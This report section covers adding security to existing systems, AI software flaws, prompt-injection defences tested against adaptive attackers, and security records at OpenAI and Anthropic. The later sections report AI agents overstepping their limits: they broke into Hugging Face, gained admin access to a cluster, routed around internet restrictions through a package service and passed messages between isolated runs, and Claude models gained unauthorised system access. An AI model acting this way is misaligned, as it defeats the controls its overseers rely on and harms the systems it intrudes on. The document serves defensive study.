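Cryptographic agility also adds risk, because a system that supports many methods has more code to check, and an attacker may be able to trick both sides into choosing an old, weak one. Researchers demonstrated this in 2015 against web servers that still accepted deliberately weakened keys from the 1990s. Switching to a stronger method also doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later.

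### Control, payment and compatibility

| Case | Who controls the equipment | Who pays for the change | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards | Banks issue cards; shops own terminals | Banks and shops | 80% of US storefronts by 2019; stripes remain |
| Cars | Owners, though some makers can update remotely | Makers | All new EU cars since 2024; few older ones |
| Medical devices | Hospitals and patients | Makers for new devices, mostly hospitals for old ones | New US devices since 2023 |
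| Routing | Tens of thousands of networks | Each network | Records for half of routes by 2024 |
| Name lookup | Owners of names and lookup services | Each of them | Under 5% of .com names signed |
| Web encryption | Site owners, under pressure from browser makers | Site owners, but certificates are free | 95–99% of Chrome traffic since 2020 |
| Post-quantum encryption | Browser makers, server owners, device makers | Each of them | 73% of browser connections to Cloudflare, 18% of origin servers |

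How quickly a system can be secured seems to depend heavily on who controls it. Tesla and Fiat Chrysler both had to repair cars that hackers could reach remotely, and Tesla finished sooner because it could update the cars itself. Browsers and origin servers show a similar gap in speed within the same migration. Web encryption is a partial exception, since millions of people own websites, but a few browser makers could pressure them all.

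Who pays for security matters most when someone else gets the benefit. The liability shift for card fraud gave shops a reason to buy chip terminals that mainly saved banks money. Signed domain names (DNSSEC) had no similar incentive, and adoption stalled even though the software was cheap. Web encryption needed less outside pressure because the sites that adopted it got the benefit themselves.

The effect of compatibility is harder to test, because old and new systems had to work together for years in every case. Compatibility lets people change at their own pace, and some of these retrofits would probably have failed without it. But it also lets attackers keep using the old weakness, as with the magnetic stripe on a chip card. The full benefit comes only when someone switches off the old method, which often nobody wants to do.

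These comparisons show more about how long retrofitting takes than about what it costs, because dollar totals exist only for the card and encryption cases and cover different things. The Jeep, the YouTube outage and the insulin pumps are well known because something went visibly wrong. Network administrators took some years to replace Telnet, a remote-login program that sent passwords unencrypted, with a secure alternative, but they did it without a recall or a law. Changes like that rarely become case histories, so a collection of famous failures probably makes retrofitting look harder than it usually is.

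### What carries over to an AI company

An AI company that owns its servers can add security to them more easily than a hospital or a carmaker can add it to its equipment. The company controls both ends of its internal connections, so it can introduce a new check, move every program over and switch off the old route by a date it chooses. It also receives most of the benefit itself. This is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic can plan to finish in months a migration that the US military expects to take years, although neither company has finished. Even so, a company may fail to secure a system it owns, as Microsoft did when it left a key from 2016 in its login system.

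The advantage weakens wherever the company depends on others. Customers' programs may need the old connection method for a while, and suppliers may hold company data on systems the company cannot change. Cloudflare plans to require its critical suppliers to protect its data with post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2027. A small AI company would have less power to impose such a requirement. A company that lets people download its model has many copies in other people's hands, as a carmaker does, but it cannot recall them.

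Website owners can replace millions of certificates in a few months because they, or their software, already replace certificates routinely. Similarly, a company that replaces its internal keys every few weeks from the start will have a tested procedure when it needs to change them all at once. The time to act on chips and start-up checks is before purchase, because a company that buys equipment with a fixed algorithm may have to keep it, isolate it or throw it away.

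## Field records and experiments: protections added to finished AI software

Researchers wrote much of today's AI software for colleagues they trusted, and it spread to companies and the open internet before anyone added basic protections. Its developers then had to change tools that other people's programs already relied on. They could usually fix a default setting with a new release, although this broke some users' programs. Prompt injection has been much harder to deal with, because it exploits the way language models read text.

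### Ray and the missing login

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across many computers. By default it had no login, so anyone who could connect to a cluster's control page could submit a job, and a job can be any program. When security researchers reported this as a vulnerability in 2023, Anyscale, the company behind Ray, defended the choice, arguing that Ray exists to run the code people send it and that operators should keep it on a closed network.

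Many operators did not. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters for about seven months. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters, some of which intruders had used to mine cryptocurrency. By November 2025 Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report, but nobody knows how many were broken into.

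Late in 2025, Ray 2.52 added token authentication, which requires every request to carry a secret set by the operator. The developers left it off by default, so existing programs kept working, but existing clusters also stayed as open as before until someone changed the setting. The two-year wait was probably due less to the difficulty of writing the check than to the disagreement over whose job it was to protect Ray.

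### Model files that can run code

A file of model weights needs to contain only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. But PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, saved its files with pickle, a Python format that can store almost any object. Loading a pickle file can run instructions hidden in it, and people routinely download such files from strangers. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, though many of these issues were probably harmless.

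In 2022 Hugging Face published a replacement format, safetensors, which has no place for code. Outside auditors found no way to make it run code, and in 2023 Hugging Face made it the default for saving models in its main library. Older files did not change. PickleBall, a 2025 paper on a safer loading tool, reported that 44.9 percent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle.

PyTorch's developers kept the old format and restricted what the loader would accept. In late 2022 they added an option to load only weights and a few simple kinds of data, but left it off by default. They began warning users in mid-2024 and made the option the default in version 2.6, in January 2025. Programs that loaded files with other contents then stopped with an error. The error message included instructions for listing the extra contents as safe or turning the restriction off by changing one argument.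 PickleBall found that restrictive loading rules would reject about 15 percent of the popular pickle models.

In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw in the restricted loader. In versions before 2.6, a malicious file could run code even with the option on, so users who had adopted it early were less safe than they thought. Safetensors avoids this kind of failure by leaving out the ability to run code, but someone has to convert the old files.

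### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. Anthropic published it in November 2024 without a standard way for a remote server to check who was allowed to use it. A revision in March 2025 added one, based on the system behind "log in with" buttons on websites. It required tool servers to do work that companies' existing login services already did, so another revision in June separated the tool server's role from the login service's. Developers who had already followed the March revision had to rework their servers.

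Authorisation also remained optional. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the internet and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools without requiring a login. The sample was small, and a visitor who can see the tools cannot necessarily use them.

Even a strict login, which can confirm that a request comes from a user's own agent, doesn't show whether the agent is making that request because of something it read in a stranger's email. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that MCP and a similar standard deal mainly with identity, permissions and network connections, and much less with agents that blindly follow instructions.

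### Why prompt injection is harder to fix

Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI reads so that the AI follows an outsider's instructions. An AI agent is especially exposed because it can send messages, change files or spend money. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) links this to an old problem called the confused deputy, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it.

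Database engineers solved a similar problem, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the remedy was to set the structure of the command first and then insert the visitor's text purely as data. This works because a database language has a grammar that separates commands from data. A language model, however, receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Developers can mark the untrusted parts and train the model to ignore instructions in them, but the model may still follow those instructions.

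Blocking all outside instructions would also stop useful work. A shopping site may require the agent to log in before paying, and a software manual is mostly instructions. The agent has to follow some of these instructions and refuse others, and the right choice often depends on what the user wanted.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating the model like an untrusted user of a computer. The program that runs the agent's tools then acts as the operating system and decides what the model may do. The paper examines four agents that run on users' own machines and can install extensions from strangers. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's working context. The agents also enforced file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could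 bypass the restrictions.

One of the four, OpenClaw, accumulated more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities between its release in November 2025 and the spring of 2026, 46 of them rated high or critical. OpenClaw's popularity attracts many people looking for flaws, which raises the count. Pirch and colleagues concluded that well-known operating-system techniques could reduce many of the weaknesses they found, though they thought some of the agents' abilities were insecure by design.

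### A model as its own guard

A language model makes a poor reference monitor because outside text can change its behaviour and nobody can verify how it will respond to every input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that there is no precise specification of what a model should allow, so engineers have nothing to verify it against. Using a second model to supervise the first helps only partly, since attackers can try to fool both.

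A guard that is usually right may still be inadequate. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a monitor that correctly refuses access 99 percent of the time. If an attacker makes 100 attempts and each has an independent 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

Repeated attacks on a real system are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in which attackers succeeded in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, a 4.7 percent success rate per attempt would have produced about 99 percent after a hundred, so the model evidently resisted some attacks however often the attackers tried.

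Controls outside the model can also fail if they leave a gap. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested with some of their safeguards disabled broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, without any outside attacker directing them. OpenAI had restricted their direct internet connections, but according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents got around this through a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make internet requests on their behalf. They also used the service to exchange messages between test runs that were supposed to be isolated. This was a failure of complete mediation and least privilege. Training the model to behave better would have made the agents less likely to use this route, but would not have closed it.

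### Filters and extra training on finished agents

The quickest ways to protect an existing agent are to screen the text it reads, add wording to its instructions, or train its model further. Researchers often test these defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment with 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill. It combines these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Task success is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly, and attack success is the share of cases in which it does what the attacker wanted.

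Most people who proposed such defences reported attack success near zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed set of known attacks or weak automated ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers, who adjust their attempts to the defence they face. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated attacks and held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

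| Defence | What it adds | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks that separate trusted from outside text, or a repeat of the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Protective wording chosen by a computer | 96–98% |
| StruQ, Meta SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | Further training of the model | 96–100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model that screens text | Above 90% |
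| PIGuard | A separate model that screens text | 71% |
| MELON | A second run that looks for actions caused by outside text | 76%, or 95% if attackers know the defence |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test of whether outside text has distracted a model | Bypassed in every case |

Meta SecAlign had earlier scored 2 percent on AgentDojo's standard attacks, and the defences in the first row had scored as low as 1 percent. The results come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers are also meant for jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers.

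Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited attacker, who learns only whether an attempt worked and has six rounds to improve it. With no defence, 52.4 percent of these attacks succeeded against an agent running OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. The filter PIGuard reduced this to 28.0 percent, and a filter from Protect AI reduced it to 15.4 percent. PIGuard had allowed 0 percent of the standard attacks, and the Protect AI filter had allowed 7.2 percent.

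Filters are therefore somewhat useful against attackers with few resources, as Nasr and colleagues also acknowledge. But Ma and colleagues found that these two filters cut an agent's task success by a quarter to a half when nobody was attacking, because they removed information the agent needed.

### CaMeL, a redesigned agent

CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, changes the structure of the agent so that outside text cannot choose its actions. Suppose that a user asks it to send Anna the address in Ben's latest email:

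1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the address, send it to Anna.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the steps and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a fixed rule, such as one that limits who may receive the information.

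A malicious instruction in Ben's email may fool the second model, but the model cannot add a step because the steps are already fixed. It could still return a false address. CaMeL does not try to prevent such misleading text, and its designers showed that some information could leak indirectly.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL processed about 2.8 times as much text as the undefended agent, which makes it more expensive to run. Those are good results for such a strong protection, but AgentDojo suits CaMeL well because the agent can plan nearly all the tasks in advance. Only 6 of the 97 tasks require it to change its plan along the way.

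Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built a harder test with 60 tasks and 560 security cases. Every task requires the agent to adapt its plan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a model in its own right:

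| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55% | 53% | 9% |
| Progent | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks, and it did the same with the three other models that Li and colleagues report in detail. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes why a fixed plan can fail even without an attacker. If the billing service has moved to a new address, a normal agent fetching last week's sales looks up the new address and carries on, but an agent with a fixed plan keeps trying the old one. Planning for every such surprise in advance is impractical, as is planning a debugging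 task, where each result determines the next step.

DRIFT, which starts with a plan and uses a model to approve changes to it, completed more tasks than CaMeL or Progent. Some of AgentDyn's designers also developed DRIFT and PIGuard, though PIGuard did poorly in their test. Meta SecAlign appears to offer the best compromise in the table, but Li and colleagues used a fixed, well-known attack. It failed in 96 percent of cases against the adaptive attackers in the twelve-defence study.

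The *AutoDojo* results combine adaptive attacks with simpler tasks. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced task success the most on four of the five models.

### Checks between an agent and its tools

A less drastic option is to leave the agent unchanged and check what it tries to do. Progent compares each use of a tool with a list of permitted uses, which a model writes from the user's request. It can run as a separate program between the agent and its tools. Narisetty and colleagues class Progent and a system called FORGE as protections that fit an existing agent, whereas CaMeL requires a rewrite. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a November comparison of agent defences, omitted CaMeL from one benchmark because a general-purpose adapter could not connect it without replacing the core of the defence.

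Narisetty and colleagues go further and call the problem of adding such checks to existing agents already solved, at least in prototype. Pirch and colleagues describe retrofitting security into an existing agent as difficult and error-prone. Both may be right, since connecting the check is fairly easy and writing the rules is hard. Progent's task success varies widely between tests:

- Ma and colleagues found that it cost at most 7 percentage points of task success on AgentDojo. It held adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini to 7.7 percent.
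- Narisetty and colleagues ran it with a small open model on part of AgentDojo. Attack success fell from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack written with Progent in mind did no better. But task success under attack fell from 45 to 27 percent, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to the model.
- In the *AgentDyn* tests, task success without an attack fell from 53 to 7 percent with GPT-4o and from 52 to 25 percent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With more tools to choose from, Progent often blocked ones the agent needed.

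The start-up that had to cut a million access grants also had to decide who needed what access, but it could spend weeks on the decision. For an agent, that decision must be made again for each request, sometimes in the middle of a task. Xiang and colleagues show how this goes wrong with a payment rule from CaMeL, which allows a transfer only if the user named the recipient. The rule prevents the agent from paying an ordinary bill whose payee appears in an email. It also doesn't restrict where the amount comes from, so if the user asks the agent to repay a friend for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a malicious page can inflate the payment.

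A check at the tools can detect that an agent is trying to send a file, but it also can't identify which text led the agent to do so. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds its protections into the program that runs the agent. These protections label text by source, examine proposed actions, limit the tools and can restore an earlier state after an attack. They reduced attack success by about 42 percent on average while the agents remained useful, but many attacks still succeeded. A company can add these protections to a finished agent only if it controls the agent's code.

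The newest design in the *AutoDojo* tests, ROPE, also tracks where information came from, and accepts sensitive details only if they trace back to the user. It lowered task success by at most 7 points and kept attack success at or below 11 percent for every type of request. Several of the *AutoDojo* researchers developed ROPE, so independent tests are important. If other researchers can reproduce these results on tasks that require new plans, protecting an agent may lower task success much less than CaMeL's record suggests.

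Users can reduce the danger without new software by making their requests more precise. With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. For more precise requests, it succeeded in at most 64 percent of cases. A company could tell its staff to give agents narrower tasks today, though agents would then be less convenient.

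### Test attackers and real ones

All of these experiments use simulated email accounts, banks and shops, and most use models that are now at least a year old. Newer models often recognise the standard attacks. In the *AutoDojo* tests, AgentDojo's standard attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 percent of the time, even with no defence added. The low rate may mean that the model is robust, or only that its developers had trained it on similar examples.

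Real attackers may have fewer chances than the strongest test attackers, who could try repeatedly and sometimes saw how confident a filter was. A criminal who sends a malicious email may never learn why it failed. But the criminal can send it to thousands of people and needs only a few successes, and a state-level attacker can spend months on one company. In the twelve-defence study, the researchers compared human competitors with an automated search on the same scenarios. The humans as a group succeeded in all of them and the search in 69 percent, so automated tests alone can make a defence look safer than it is.

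None of the experiments compares adding a protection early with adding the same one late. CaMeL's fixed plans would make a new agent less useful too, and much of the difficulty of prompt injection comes from how language models work, regardless of when a developer starts on security. Starting late adds the work of rewriting the agent and everything connected to it, which none of the experiments measured. A developer can reduce that work by sending all of an agent's actions through one narrow interface and recording the source of the text it reads, because better checks will probably need both.

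## Company records: how leading AI developers have tightened security since 2022

The leading AI companies have tightened their security over the past four years while growing quickly. Outsiders have learned about these changes mainly from current and former employees who talk to reporters, the companies' own announcements, and incidents that became public. The records are fullest for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI made its biggest known changes after incidents, while Anthropic set out in advance which protections it would add as its models became more capable.

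### Early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI employees were worried about security before the company released ChatGPT in late 2022. In a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026, five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised their concerns with senior leaders and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. They believed outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn about OpenAI's technology fairly easily.

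One concern was the shared repository where OpenAI stored most of its code. Anyone with access could see the inner workings of many of the company's projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. Technology companies often use a single repository so that engineers can reuse and correct one another's code. The density and complexity of OpenAI's repository may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI also kept many research documents on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and on Slack, a workplace chat service.

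Three of the people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and the company did not always check the changes for security problems.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository contains only part of its code and no model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It also pointed to its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who joined in October 2024.

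Both accounts may be accurate, since the employees mostly described the past and OpenAI mostly the present. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. If so, OpenAI has added some of the access limits that the start-up with a million grants needed to its existing systems, but it has not said how long this took or how much work it disrupted.

### Break-ins and a hidden recorder

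In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That limits the damage, but it also means staff were discussing the company's leading model where any employee, or anyone who took over an employee's account, could read about it, so strict controls on the model's weights would not have prevented this loss.

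Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, had written an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some board members after the break-in. His 2024 essay series drew on an argument he had already made inside the company, and he was hardly a neutral observer of OpenAI's response.

In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Through those accounts they reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them for reporting the break-in and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. About three years after the first intrusion, stolen access to a few employees' accounts could still expose work from across the company.

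Insiders are harder to keep out. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a man who was then an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and a Saudi royal was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. No court had ruled on these accusations when Reuters reported them.

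OpenAI said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". The programme found the recorder, though some former employees told Reuters the discovery had not surprised them. If the account of the AI tool is correct, such tools also make excess access more dangerous. A tool that inherits an employee's unneeded access to thousands of documents can find the relevant page in seconds, whereas the employee once had to search through them.

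### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI made its most disruptive known security changes after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools able to reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, safer way to run code. Staff then had to review the remaining jobs one at a time. Some could safely restart under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

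OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it described these measures on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving its upcoming Astra models were waiting to be moved to safer systems. The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not give a total.

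Automated monitors now watch OpenAI's most capable models at work and pass suspicious activity to more thorough investigators. OpenAI has published an estimate that this takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored work. If that work keeps 10,000 chips busy, the monitoring needs the equivalent of another 2,000.

In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it pauses internal training or holds back models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It said its new requirements slow releases. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, after what it describes as a significant restructuring of its internal research systems.

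Acting late caused part of this burden. Researchers had built their jobs around easier access, so staff had to examine each job and often rework it. A company that had isolated such jobs from the start would have avoided much of that work, though its researchers would have worked under the restrictions for longer.

Other parts of the burden have little to do with when the measures were added. The monitors would use about the same share of computing power whenever a company introduced them. OpenAI also raised its standards because its models had become better at hacking, and it concluded only on August 7, 2026 that the Astra models might have reached a critical level. Applying the same measures in 2022 would have slowed research on models that posed little hacking danger. The pauses therefore support Aschenbrenner's prediction that an unprepared lab would lose research time, but they do not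 show how much time earlier preparation would have saved.

### A quarter of the engineers

Also in August, senior executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. Only one of the people who spoke to Reuters gave this figure, but OpenAI later announced something similar. India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* says the company assigned a quarter of its product engineers to look for vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* says the company asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time.

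The proportion therefore seems fairly reliable, but the amount of work does not. The headline figure could mean that a quarter of OpenAI's engineers worked on security full-time for one week, which would have taken about 0.5 percent of a year's engineering, or for six months, which would have taken 12.5 percent.

The effort overlapped with the company-wide sprint whose repair rates are given earlier, and OpenAI is planning another. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security start-up Cathedral Systems would join it. Reuters says it had asked the company for comment before the announcement. OpenAI has also more than quadrupled what it pays outsiders who report critical flaws.

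Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, doubts that any of the leading companies will go far enough. He wrote on X that in such close competition their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The pauses are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since OpenAI did slow down. But it did so after its agents had broken into another company and officials, including some at the White House, had started asking questions.

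OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* describes security as a cornerstone of the design of Stargate, the company's data-centre project. Including security before the buildings go up could spare OpenAI some of the hardware changes that are hardest to make later, but the statement is a promise about design and contains no results.

### Anthropic's plan to add security as models improve

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an attempt to decide in advance when stronger protection would be justified. For example, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model became able to help people make biological weapons. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. These levels are separate from RAND's security levels, despite the similar name.

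A company with such a plan does not have to pay for strong protection before it has a dangerous model, but it must notice a dangerous capability early enough to prepare for it. If the protections take 15 months to install and the company recognises the danger six months before the model is ready, it must either delay the model by nine months or run it for that long without the protections.

In the version history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the security controls it was planning for ASL-3 in October 2024. The list covers 17 areas, and many of the measures were already in place. They included:

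- Temporary access to model weights, granted only after another employee approves it
- Research tools that do not give their users direct access to the weights
- Staff computers that run only approved software
- Fake model weights that raise an alarm if someone opens them
- Searches of offices for listening devices

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025, about 20 months after the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that the company did this alone and at "reasonable costs" to its operations, and that making stronger safeguards a condition of release pushed staff to build them. Anthropic published no cost figures, but its experience suggests that a growing AI company can add this level of protection without halting its business. Anthropic had planned the work for more than a year, but OpenAI had not done so for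 the measures it took in the summer of 2026.

### A narrower standard, eight days before the deadline

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

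Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It was mainly worried that many people would use a model without safeguards to make weapons, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees were capable of stealing a model, so protecting against them would change the overall risk very little. Its concern about AI systems speeding up AI research was that the systems themselves might commit sabotage, which does not require anyone to steal weights.

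Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a company should not quietly lower a requirement just before it has to meet it. His complaint about the process is fair even if Anthropic's reasoning is sound. Anthropic wrote the standard and also judged its own compliance, so outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier version would have delayed the new model.

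The reasoning also covers only catastrophic misuse of 2025 models, so it is no reason to worry less about employees who take research secrets. The known cases at Google and OpenAI both involve employees, and one ended in convictions. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disloyal employees, so a company can meet Anthropic's ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought every leading developer should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out the two columns side by side. The parts most relevant to theft are:

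| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans for itself | What it recommends to the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security at roughly SL4 |
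| Take over or dramatically speed up AI research | Finish experimental security projects, keep central records of critical development work and have AI search them for threats | Security at roughly SL4, with controls on insiders that extend to the chief executive |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the last column on its own, but it makes some promises that depend on its competitors. If it had a clear lead in developing a model able to automate AI research, it would delay development until it could argue strongly that it had contained the catastrophic risks. If every competitor close to such a model had strong protections, it would delay development until it had matched them. If one competitor adopted a much better protection at a reasonable cost, Anthropic would try to match it but would not necessarily delay development.

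None of these promises requires a delay when a competitor with weak protections is close behind. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause. Its main argument is that if one developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world may be no safer, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development.

For theft, this argument depends on how similar the models are. If two companies have equally capable models, one at SL4 and the other at SL2, a government that wants such a model can steal it from the second company. The first company's spending then protects its own business but stops very few attackers from getting the capability. If the first company's model is far ahead, there is no comparable model to steal elsewhere, and the spending protects everyone. Anthropic's promise for when it leads follows the same logic.

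Anthropic also gave practical reasons, including that its capability thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not call the risk low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. More powerful models had appeared by the time longer experiments finished. Anthropic responded by adding safeguards early, but admitted that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also pointed out that RAND expects the highest security level to require government help.

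These difficulties weaken the case for waiting for a clear warning, because any warning may be ambiguous. They are also a reason not to treat the 2023 policy as a firm schedule. By 2026 the company had replaced its most demanding requirements with recommendations, before its models had reached the levels that would have triggered those requirements.

### The July 2027 target

Anthropic now publishes security goals with dates. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) describes a list of improvements across many areas of security, meant to harden internal systems against attempts to steal its models or tamper with their training. The company aims to complete "a strong majority" of them by July 1, 2027. The public version omits sensitive details that might help attackers, which also makes the goal hard for outsiders to check.

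In the same document, Anthropic says that AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4 for that level of capability. The company expects to have achieved most of its goals by then, but the broad security upgrade is not among the five it names. By Anthropic's own dates, a model that needs SL4 protection could therefore arrive months before the company finishes the upgrade, and the company does not say that the upgrade will reach SL4.

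In May 2026 Anthropic also postponed the first phase of its experimental security projects, from May 15 to September 30, so that the people working on them could speed up its general security improvements. Putting the general improvements first is probably better, since an attacker needs only one weak point, but the delay shows that even a company with money and a public plan cannot do everything at once. Early discussions had also made Anthropic doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

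### What Anthropic admits it cannot stop

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on August 14. In that report, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic said it was investing in stronger protections and did not believe that any leading AI developer had yet reached the necessary level.

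Anthropic has also disclosed failures at its suppliers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors who labelled data for the company exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used it to run models that were not part of their work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They did not take any weights or customer data. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the unauthorized access had been possible for several weeks.

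A separate failure occurred in a testing environment that another company had set up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that a misconfiguration there led to three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In both this failure and the earlier one, the weak point was in someone else's system. Anthropic can impose conditions on its suppliers, but it cannot redesign their systems as freely as its own.

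In late October 2026, Cathedral Systems, which OpenAI hired soon afterward, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic told Reuters that the data included some business contact details and basic records of user accounts. The reply Reuters reported did not mention the model details. If Cathedral's account is right, Anthropic had much the same weakness that OpenAI had in 2023, despite years of planning that concentrated on protecting model weights.

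Both companies have tried to preserve an open research culture, partly to attract scientists who are used to discussing their work freely. A company that restricts discussion to prevent leaks may also lose ideas, and neither company has measured this loss.

### Google and the engineer with valid access

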